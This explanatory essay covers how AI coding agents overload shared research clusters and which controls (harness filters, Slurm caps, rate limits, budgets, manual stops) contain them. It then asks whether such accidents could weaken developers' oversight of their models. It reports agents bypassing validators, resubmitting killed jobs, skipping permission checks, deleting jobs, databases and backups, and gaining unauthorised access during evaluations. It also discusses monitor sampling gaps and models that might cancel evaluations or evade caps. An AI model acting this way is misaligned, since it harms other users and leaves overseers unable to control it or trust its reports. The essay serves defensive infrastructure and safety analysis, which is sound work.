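A harness can inspect each command before running it. The University of Southern California does this for Claude Code and Codex on its two clusters, according to USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* page, last updated in July 2026. A script reads every proposed command, then blocks it, allows it or asks the user. On login nodes, it blocks programs that launch parallel training and tells the agent to move the work into a Slurm job. The user sees each job script and must approve it before submission. The centre ran hundreds of invented commands through the script without executing them, then tried more than sixty real scenarios during a maintenance window.

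These checks apply only to the centre's managed copies of the programs. Users can't loosen the rules in those copies, but USC CARC acknowledges that they can install their own copy of Codex. A check on a command's text also misses any effects that the text doesn't reveal. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent can get the same effect through a script or another program. They note that stronger isolation works in the operating system, which can restrict a process whatever command started it.

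Approval requests work only if the user reads them. NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre, warns of approval fatigue, where users stop paying attention because they get so many routine requests. At the median rate on Harvard's cluster, one agent issues about 210 commands an hour and four issue about 850. Asking only about job submissions, as the USC script does for routine work, keeps the number of requests manageable. But a user who approves a job script may not notice that its last line submits the script again.

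The validator in ASCEND checks each job request against the site's rules before passing it to Slurm. Liu and colleagues gave it 30 requests that broke a rule, including one with the violation hidden behind six megabytes of padding. It rejected 29 and held the other for approval because it asked for 10 node-hours, above the threshold of 8. The validator also rejected three of 14 legitimate requests because it only searches for words, and in each case a comment or help file warned against a forbidden action.

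For a runaway, the validator's gaps matter more than its score. The 8-hour threshold applies to each request separately, so an agent could submit a hundred 7-node-hour jobs without triggering it. The system doesn't detect duplicates if the agent resubmits a job after losing the scheduler's reply. The agent can also bypass the validator by calling Slurm's ordinary submission command, as it did in all four of the paper's demonstrations. The ComputeWise harness avoided some waste by requiring a purpose for every job, but it too depends on the agent submitting its work through it.

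### Caps on jobs and GPUs

The scheduler's limits apply however the agent submits its jobs. In Slurm, MaxSubmitJobs limits how many jobs a user can have waiting or running, and Slurm rejects any beyond that number. MaxJobs limits how many can run at once, and the rest wait in the queue. MaxTRESPerUser can cap how many GPUs one user holds. Kubernetes has similar quotas for each namespace, a named division of the cluster. With MaxSubmitJobs set to 500, the flood of 160,000 submissions in the earlier example would have had at most 500 jobs waiting or running at once.

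Administrators can easily set these caps in a way that has no effect. Slurm doesn't enforce them unless the site turns on enforcement. Where several levels set the same limit, Slurm uses the first one it finds in a fixed order, even if a later one is stricter. In an example from SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, the rules for a partition allow 20 running jobs per user and the user's own record allows four. The user can run 20 because the partition's rules come first. Lowering the limit on one user's record after an incident may therefore change nothing.

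A cap on the number of jobs also doesn't limit how quickly they turn over. If a user can run 50 jobs at once and each crashes after 30 seconds, the scheduler still has to start and finish 6,000 jobs an hour. The cap doesn't count the steps inside each job either. SchedMD's support ticket *slurmctld DoS with a simple srun loop* describes an array of only ten tasks, each of which kept launching trivial job steps in the background. Over 6,500 messages to the nodes piled up in the controller, and scheduling practically stalled.

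GPU quotas prevent one user from taking the whole cluster, but they don't distinguish useful work from waste within the quota. They can also block the work the cluster exists for. A limit of 32 GPUs per user would contain a careless sweep, but it would also block a 64-GPU training run. Sites usually solve this by granting exceptions, and an agent using an account with an exception gets the higher limit too.

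### Request rate limits

Slurm added a limit on each user's requests to the controller in version 23.02. The administrator who reported the problem with job steps wrote that this effectively solved it. The limiter works as a token bucket. Each request uses one token, and the bucket refills at a steady rate until it is full. As Slurm's source code shows, every user has a separate bucket. Starting from a full bucket, the most requests a user can make in t seconds is

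N = B + r × t

B is the bucket size and r is the number of tokens added each second. Slurm's defaults are 30 tokens and two a second, which allow 150 requests in the first minute. The agent that checked 2,000 jobs every five seconds would have sent 24,000 in that time. When the tokens run out, Slurm's commands wait a second and retry automatically, so the only effect on the agent is a slower command.

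In October 2023, users at the Technical University of Denmark complained about the RPC rate limiter. Some of them used workflow software that submitted 500 to 1,000 jobs at once and could not easily use job arrays. Nielsen (2023) reported in *RPC rate limit support* that the controller was accepting only about two of these jobs every five seconds, so 1,000 submissions would take about 42 minutes. The site had already raised the refill rate to 50, which should have allowed far more, so the limiter may not have been the only cause. But a site that uses the limiter to slow down agents would probably see similar complaints.

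Nielsen (2023), in *RPC rate limiting for different users*, explained the following month that the settings also had to be the same for everyone. A site couldn't give agents a lower rate than people, or give a higher rate to a web portal that submits jobs for hundreds of users. Samuel (2021), in *Rate Limiting of RPC calls*, described an older alternative, in which Slurm's commands count a user's requests in a local file and hold back the excess. This keeps the excess requests from reaching the controller, but users can work around it.

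A per-user limit doesn't prevent many users from overloading the controller together. If 300 users' agents each send two requests a second, the total is 600, more than the example controller could answer. Slurm also exempts its own system account, which sent nearly 90% of the requests in Harvard's May 2020 incident. The limiter counts requests regardless of their size, and it doesn't cover the accounting database. The query that crashed Harvard's scheduler in May 2026 was a single request to that database. A separate Slurm setting, MaxQueryTimeRange, rejects database queries that cover too long a period.

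### Storage quotas and metadata throttling

File systems such as Lustre let administrators set quotas on bytes and files for each user, group or project. A limit on files would have stopped the billion-file accumulation on Isambard-AI early. But a quota doesn't limit searches, because reading a directory adds no files or bytes. It can also lead an agent to delete files, which is a problem if the agent chooses the wrong ones. In one large automated research campaign, a command that deleted checkpoints to free disk space was among those the agents ran most often.

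To limit searches, a site has to control the rate of requests. Zheng and colleagues write that parallel file systems offer little control over metadata operations. Lustre does have one such control, but it is off by default. An administrator can switch its Network Request Scheduler from handling requests in order of arrival to a token bucket filter, which can cap the request rate for a user, a node, a job or a type of request. The server queues any excess.

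Suppose a site limits each user to 2,000 metadata requests a second on a server that can handle 100,000. An agent that walks a tree of a million files, at two requests per file, then takes about 17 minutes and uses only 2% of the server's capacity. The limit works well against one agent, but if the agents of 50 different users search at once, they can still use the server's full capacity.

The same limit delays large jobs as they start. If each process needs 5,000 requests to load its software, a 64-GPU job with one process per GPU makes 320,000 requests and waits 160 seconds. A 4,096-GPU job makes about 20 million and waits almost three hours. Packing the software into a single file avoids most of these requests. Otherwise, the site needs a higher limit for large jobs.

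### Time limits and GPU budgets

A time limit ends a job even if everyone has forgotten it. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* requires agents to set an explicit time limit for every job, partly to protect the queue from jobs that an agent starts and then loses track of. Kubernetes jobs can have a deadline too, and by default Kubernetes marks a job as failed after six retries.

A site needs a limit on total use to stop a chain of jobs that each have their own time limit. Slurm's GrpTRESMins sets a budget of GPU-minutes for all of an account's jobs, including finished ones. A budget of 5,000 GPU-hours would stop a chain of 64-GPU jobs after about 78 hours, regardless of the number of jobs.

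When the budget runs out, Slurm kills the account's running jobs, including a colleague's training run if a lab shares the account. Slurm's "safe" option prevents this by starting a job only if the remaining budget covers its full time limit. But agents that request 48 hours for every short trial would then reserve most of the budget without using it, and the colleague's next run couldn't start.

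Batch time limits also don't apply to an agent on a login node, since the agent isn't a job.

### Load shedding

If the total load is still too high, a service can reject some requests early so that it can answer the rest, which is called load shedding. Kubernetes does this with API Priority and Fairness, which divides the API server's capacity among classes of request. Within a class, it usually groups requests by user or namespace and assigns each group to a few queues, so that a flood from one client fills only some of them. When those queues are full, the server rejects further requests with a "too many requests" error and a time to wait before retrying. Requests for large lists count as more than one request.

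This limit protects the API server's time but not its database, which an agent can still fill with old records if it creates pods slowly enough. The server also exempts its most privileged group of administrators, so the limit doesn't stop an agent using one of their credentials, even though that agent can do the most damage.

Slurm's max_rpc_cnt setting makes the controller put off scheduling jobs when it has too many requests to handle, until it has caught up. Users get responses sooner, but a flood of polling requests can leave GPUs idle while jobs wait in the queue.

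Rejecting a request takes some work too. If the service can answer C requests a second, receives X, and spends a fraction c of the normal effort on each rejection, the number it can answer is

S = (C − cX) / (1 − c), when X is larger than C

Load shedding works only if most clients slow down after a rejection, because rejecting requests also uses capacity. If a service can answer 500 requests a second and rejecting one takes a tenth as much work as answering it, the service can answer about 489 a second when it receives 600, but only 278 when it receives 2,500. At 5,000, it spends all its time on rejections.

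### What a useful refusal contains

Whether an agent slows down depends partly on the error message it gets. Argonne National Laboratory limits how many processes and threads each user can have on a login node. ALCF's *AI Guidance* explains that when a user reaches the limit, existing processes continue, but new ones hang or fail with errors such as "Resource temporarily unavailable". An agent may take "temporarily" as a reason to retry, but retries won't work until some of the user's processes end, and the agent may well have started most of them.

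The same page warns agents to test connections to other Argonne systems before running them in a loop. After enough failed attempts, the other system may block the login node, which could cut off everyone who connects from that node until someone with the right access removes the block.

When Slurm rejects a submission, its usual message reports a policy violation and lists the submission limit, the job's size and its time limit as possible reasons. An agent could reasonably try a smaller job, then a shorter one, then a different account, and each attempt sends another request. Newer versions of Slurm also print a code for the limit involved, but not how long that limit will last.

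Zheng and colleagues argue that storage systems should signal backpressure in a form agents can act on, so that a throttled agent combines or postpones its requests instead of repeating them. For a full job queue, a useful message might state the limit, confirm that no job was accepted, and offer an alternative to retrying: "Not queued. You have 500 of 500 allowed jobs. Retrying will fail until some finish, probably in 40 minutes. Combine the rest into one array, or ask your user." If the queue is full for many users, the suggested times need jitter too.

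This proposal is untested, but agents seem to respond well to clear errors, as they did to memory failures at Harvard. In the architecture project, the agent sometimes misread Slurm's output and treated waiting jobs as running. The researchers fixed this with a wrapper that returned only "queued", "running" or "finished". The USC script similarly blocks a command on the login node with a message that directs the agent to Slurm.

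Throttling without a message can also cause trouble. Lustre's filter delays requests instead of rejecting them, so the agent sees only a search that seems stuck. If the harness ends the search after two minutes and the agent restarts it, the server repeats the same work and the search never finishes.

### Agents that submit a job and sleep

An agent that sleeps until its job ends doesn't need to poll. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts a job with a command that returns at once. Separate services run the job and wake the agent by sending the result to its session. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents used this design in October 2026 during a 104-hour campaign in which they improved a small language model. The ComputeWise paper cites GPU figures from the same campaign.

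The sessions spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs and used no tokens while they waited. If the four sessions had each queried a scheduler every five seconds during that time, they would have sent about 260,000 queries. Sleeping also wasted little GPU time, as GPUs sat idle waiting for their agent for less than 1% of GPU-hours. A typical agent turn took four seconds, and a typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours.

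In this design the jobs belong to the services, so they keep running if the agent's session ends. The services also keep a lasting record of every request and result. Three of the four nodes had to be replaced during the campaign, and each time the session resumed from the record on a new node. The team lost 23 GPU-hours of running work. Such a record should also prevent a new session from resubmitting the same sweep, although the campaign didn't test this directly.

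The results are weak evidence about sharing, because each agent had an eight-GPU node to itself. The design also encourages agents to keep several jobs running, and sleeping between jobs doesn't limit how many they submit. A hung job would never wake its agent, so a time limit is still necessary. The architecture project set a stricter limit of one job at a time. Its agent submitted about 150 jobs in ten weeks, or roughly two a day, which is very unlikely to flood a scheduler but is very slow for research.

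Earlier versions of Athanor had a set form for each experiment, an approval before it ran, and a central scheduler. Zhou and colleagues concluded that these controls constrained stronger agents more than they helped, though this was their impression and not a measured comparison. An agent with its own node can't delay anyone else's work, but on a shared cluster it can, so the same approvals might be worth the delay there.

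### One account, several agents

Almost all these limits count by user account, and no unit that a cluster can easily count corresponds to one agent.

| Unit | What goes wrong when a limit counts by it |
|---|---|
| Process | Each tool call starts a new process, so the count starts again |
| Job | An agent on a login node isn't in a job, and a resubmitted job starts with a clean record |
| Agent session | A restarted agent has a new session, and subagents may have their own |
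| User account | Several agents and their user share one allowance, so one agent's search can slow the user's training run |
| Project | One agent uses up the allowance of the whole lab |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that, for storage, neither the process nor the account is the right unit to limit. A limit low enough to contain a metadata storm may also slow a legitimate parallel job. The user account is still the most practical choice because every part of the cluster already recognises it. LUMI works around the problem by advising users to run no more than one agent.

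Zheng and colleagues propose that clusters treat agents as a separate class of user, with policies and interfaces suited to how they work. In return, agents should consider site rules and the harm they may do to other users. They argue that a ban would give up the benefits of agents and be hard to enforce, because agents use the same shell, files and scheduler commands as people. Treating agents as ordinary users, however, lets the present problems grow as more people use agents. A separate identity would let a site slow down or stop one agent without locking out its user.

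The proposal has two weak points. If every agent has its own allowance, a user can get more resources by starting more agents, so the site would also have to cap each user's total. And if agents have stricter limits than people, users have a reason to hide them. Users may also hide an agent by accident. ASCEND's agent runs on the researcher's laptop and sends commands to the cluster over an ordinary secure connection, so the method used at Harvard would probably miss it. Sites would do better to offer users something for registering an agent, such as a faster queue for short trials.

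### What computing centres allow

The centres' own rules range from banning autonomous agents to giving detailed help with using them. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* prohibits any set-up in which an AI system acts repeatedly, without approval of each action, until it reaches a goal. It specifically forbids agents from directing subagents or resubmitting jobs based on earlier results. It also doesn't count safeguards that exist only in a prompt as human oversight. Both the architecture project and the Athanor campaign would break these rules. The university's *Agentic AI* explains that agents may still run commands that a user has reviewed and approved.

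A ban like this prevents overnight runaways if people obey it. But heavy use at Harvard suggests that many researchers elsewhere would be reluctant to give up agents. Purdue RCAC takes nearly the opposite approach and publishes instructions for running five agent harnesses on its clusters.

Clemson University allows coding assistants but bans them from login nodes, and it also forbids rapid loops of Slurm commands. ALCF recommends running them on compute nodes. Running the agent inside a job protects the login node and limits the time, memory and processor use of the agent's own processes. But an agent that spends 87% of its time waiting, as Athanor's did, would leave its allocation mostly idle, so its job should request only a core or two and no GPU.

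LUMI's published guide sets no numerical limit on polling, although LUMI says it may enforce stricter rules if the machine's stability requires them. A draft from LUMI would forbid any tool from polling Slurm every few seconds.

Nearly all the centres hold users responsible for whatever their agents do. This gives users a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help them notice a fault that occurs overnight.

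### Stopping by hand

Several centres reserve the right to stop an agent without warning. Arizona's policy allows staff to act as soon as behaviour looks autonomous, before they know what the user intended.

It is safer to block new submissions from the account, then stop the agent, and only then cancel its jobs. If staff cancel the jobs first, the agent may submit them again, as agents on Isambard-AI did when administrators killed their tasks. In Slurm, an administrator can block submissions by setting the user's MaxSubmitJobs to zero, but if the partition's rules set their own value, Slurm uses that one and the agent can keep submitting. Cancelling the jobs in small batches avoids the wave of completions that stalled Harvard's scheduler again in 2020.

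Staff can't kill an agent that runs on a researcher's laptop. They can only close its connections and block the account, which also locks out the researcher.

Automatic stops can also fail. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, one failed at OpenAI in September 2026, and a training run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A university cluster may have nobody on duty to step in. If a runaway takes 64 GPUs at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, it uses about 4,000 GPU-hours. A weekend budget of 500 GPU-hours for unattended agents would end it in under eight hours.

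## Whether such accidents can do more than waste compute

On the modest view, a runaway costs GPU-hours and delay, and little else. Training runs resume from their checkpoints, and operators can stop the jobs. Suppose an accident leaves 10,000 GPUs idle for two and a half hours, about as long as OpenAI's training run continued after its automatic stop failed. At a rental price of $3.49 per GPU-hour, the idle time costs

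10,000 × 2.5 × $3.49 = $87,250

It would cost $175,000 at about $7 per GPU-hour, the price in the DN42 comparison. Neither figure includes the cost of delaying the projects, but 2.5 hours is only 0.1% of a 100-day training run.

The cost rises steeply if the run loses saved work as well.

| What happens to a 10,000-GPU run | GPU-hours lost | Cost at $3.49 |
|---|---|---|
| It sits idle for 2.5 hours | 25,000 | $87,250 |
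| It also crashes, with hourly checkpoints | 30,000 | about $105,000 |
| It also crashes, with daily checkpoints | 145,000 | about $506,000 |
| An agent deletes every checkpoint after 30 days | 7.2 million | about $25 million |

*Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a live database and its backups after finding an access token in an unrelated file. The database belonged to PocketOS, which makes software that rental businesses use for reservations and payments, so the deletion also harmed people who had nothing to do with the agent. Checkpoints on a GPU cluster are equally vulnerable if an agent's account can delete every copy.

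### When the lost jobs are safety tests

The more worrying view is that an accident could weaken a developer's control over its own models. This view rests on four premises: safety evaluations and monitoring run on the same infrastructure that fails, agents act faster than people can respond, many agents make mistakes at the same time, and people rely on agents to repair the damage.

Some evidence suggests that evaluations share infrastructure with agents' ordinary work. One example is the case at Anthropic in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview took down other users' evaluations. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes another case at the company, on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and outdated instructions made it start subagents that skipped permission checks. One of them deleted a large number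 of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee nor the subagents, so the company found out about the problem only through the deletion.

Even if some of those jobs were safety evaluations, the immediate loss was the time needed to run them again. A lost evaluation becomes a safety problem if the developer goes ahead without it, or if a fault changes a result and nobody notices. For example, Anthropic's CoBench test asks a model to diagnose problems from the company's past work. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic regards a score of 85% as the level at which a model could fully substitute for its research staff. Suppose a model can solve 88% of the problems, but overloaded storage makes 5% of its attempts time out and the test counts these as failures. The model then scores about 84% and appears to fall short of that level.

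That scenario is conjecture, and staff would usually rerun the test after a burst of time-outs. It is also very unlikely to have affected the August results. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 62.8%, so a fault would have had to spoil about a quarter of the attempts to bring a true score of 85% down to that level.

Much of Anthropic's monitoring examines saved transcripts after the event, so an outage that leaves the transcripts intact only delays the review, which is less serious than losing the record. From May 2025 to April 2026, a single flag switched off the classifiers that should have blocked dangerous biology requests in traffic from human-feedback vendors. It also switched off the log of what the classifiers would have caught, across about 133 million exchanges. Overload did not cause this failure, but the case shows that two safeguards can fail together when they depend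 on one component. No runaway job described so far disabled a developer's safety monitoring.

### Nine seconds and three months

The speed at which agents can cause damage is well documented. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. But a flood of jobs usually builds up over minutes or hours, so people have a chance to stop it if they notice.

Operators may not notice such accidents for a long time. In July 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began checking its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

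*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the incidents occurred in a class of traffic that Anthropic's monitor sampled at a rate of only 0.2%. If the monitor picks requests independently, an agent has to make about 350 requests before there is a 50% chance that the monitor checks at least one. Runaways are easier to spot than break-ins because someone usually notices that jobs or GPUs are missing. But preventing a fast deletion requires a control that blocks the command, since monitoring after the event is too late.

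Most evidence that many agents err together comes from experiments, such as those in which identical agents all chose the same server. A security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute gives some idea of how often a mistake might recur. The institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real targets on the internet. At that rate, about 80 out of 1,000 agents in the same situation would do so. But the institute had removed the usual safeguards and set a task about attacking computers, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary cluster work. Anthropic found that each of its own incidents involved a single Claude instance, which never tried to coordinate with other agents. But agents can fail together without coordinating if they all depend on the same faulty service.

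The premise about repairs has the least support. OpenAI's researchers take infrastructure problems to agents, and Mowshowitz infers from the August risk report that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews. These agents need GPUs too, so an accident on the machines that serve them could make them unavailable when engineers most need them. But OpenAI's engineers repaired the outage of December 2024 themselves, and they stopped the training run by hand in September 2026. It is uncertain whether engineers could still do this after several more years of delegation. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by having its staff restore a test cluster without agents once or twice a year.

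### Separate machines and a manual stop

The chain depends on all four premises, so a developer can break it by making any one of them false. The most direct way is to run evaluations and monitoring on separate machines and storage, and to keep a way of stopping jobs without the shared scheduler or an agent. At $3.49 per GPU-hour, a company that set aside 200 of its 10,000 GPUs would tie up about $17,000 of GPU time a day. Most of that wouldn't be an extra cost, because the company has to run the evaluations somewhere.

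Some of this separation already exists. Anthropic ran the security evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so a runaway job there would have had little chance of disrupting them. But such separation can be incomplete. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the Claude models reached the internet through an open network path that neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew about.

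Anthropic also wrote in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It was discussing ambitious projects to protect itself against the world's best-resourced attackers. Keeping one team's overloaded storage from slowing another team's evaluations is a much easier problem.

The objection is strong on present evidence, since none of the incidents described so far completed the whole chain. A deleted dataset or a wrong evaluation result is a more realistic worry, because either could happen even if only one or two of the premises held.

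### What Anthropic counts as misalignment

Developers also have to decide whether to include accidents like these in their risk assessments. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* called its first threat model "Sabotage". The August report renamed it "Misalignment in high-stakes settings".

The August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, defines misalignment as a property of a single computation that a model performs in a given context. The computation must influence the model's output, or plausibly be able to. A reasonable person who fully understood the situation would also have to consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. An agent that errs because it lacks information or ability doesn't meet this second condition.

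Anthropic's April risk update for Mythos Preview makes the same exclusion of honest mistakes that Mowshowitz reports, and also excludes intentional misuse. But it does cover unintended harm that is a side effect of a misaligned action. The August definitions similarly call misalignment "harm-inducing" whether or not the harm is intended. Whether an accident is covered therefore seems to depend on whether the action was misaligned, even if the agent intended no harm.

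The Mythos Preview evaluation case probably crosses that line, because a reasonable person could well find ignoring specific warnings clearly objectionable. If an agent had cancelled the same evaluations because it misread a job name, that would have been an honest mistake, although its colleagues would have lost just as much work.

### The dispute over honest mistakes

Mowshowitz argues that the assessment should include incidental harm. The main example is OpenAI's failure of July 2026, in which a model under test reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz accepts that the hack could count as intentional harm, but considers most of the other harm incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training pipeline and so, in effect, to its safety research. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including the targeted undermining of safety research, and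 claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. Mowshowitz replies that ruling out these eight doesn't rule out others. An accident that damages safety research can do as much harm as sabotage, yet it isn't on the list.

According to Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an AI that isn't misaligned under Anthropic's definition can still cause misalignment through sloppiness, for example when it starts a group of subagents or trains a new model. The original error would be one of ability or execution, and the misalignment would come later. The deleted jobs at Anthropic show how such an error could happen, since one agent's outdated instructions produced subagents that skipped permission checks outside the company's monitoring. Nothing suggests that those subagents were misaligned, so the later misalignment remains conjecture.

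Accidents and misalignment are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. A job cap will contain a careless sweep, but a misaligned model may look for another account to evade the cap. Accidents and misalignment also differ in which jobs they affect. If one evaluation in 200 would reveal a dangerous ability, an accident that cancels one at random has a 0.5% chance of cancelling that one, while a model trying to hide the ability would cancel it deliberately. In an October 2025 Anthropic report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues treated sabotage separately from errors such as hallucination because sabotage poses distinct risks that emerge at high capability.

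A broad definition could also make the word "misalignment" useless. The forum comment *Is every undesired behavior an AI system exhibits "misalignment"* gives the example of a navigation app whose developers make several changes that each test well. They monitor how many vehicles a single collision diverts, but not the combined total. If the app then jams a road, calling it misaligned doesn't help anyone fix it. Many cluster failures are similar, because every agent stays within its own limit but nobody monitors the combined total.

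A developer may struggle to tell which kind of failure has occurred. Anthropic's description of its security incidents changed within weeks. In July it called them closer to harness and operational failures than to alignment failures, Virtualization Review reports. According to criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it also told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. By 9 September, Anthropic was calling Claude's actions misaligned, though narrow in scope.

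The label can determine whether an event affects the risk rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The job deletion is harder to classify, because Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A rule that excludes honest mistakes works only if the developer can recognise them, which is difficult when agents are unmonitored.

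One alternative is to start from what an agent did and investigate the motive later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* comes close to this when it compares the OpenAI incident with a list of indicators that people are losing control of an AI system. One indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition, could also describe an agent that takes another team's GPUs by mistake, but not a runaway job that stays within its quota.

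Anthropic disclosed the job deletion in its August report, but under failures of safety processes, separately from the misalignment assessment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review for METR, assessed only the misalignment section and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Developers could investigate accidents and misalignment separately and still count the harm from both. For a cluster, they would report how many safety evaluations agents had cancelled, delayed or corrupted, whatever the reason.
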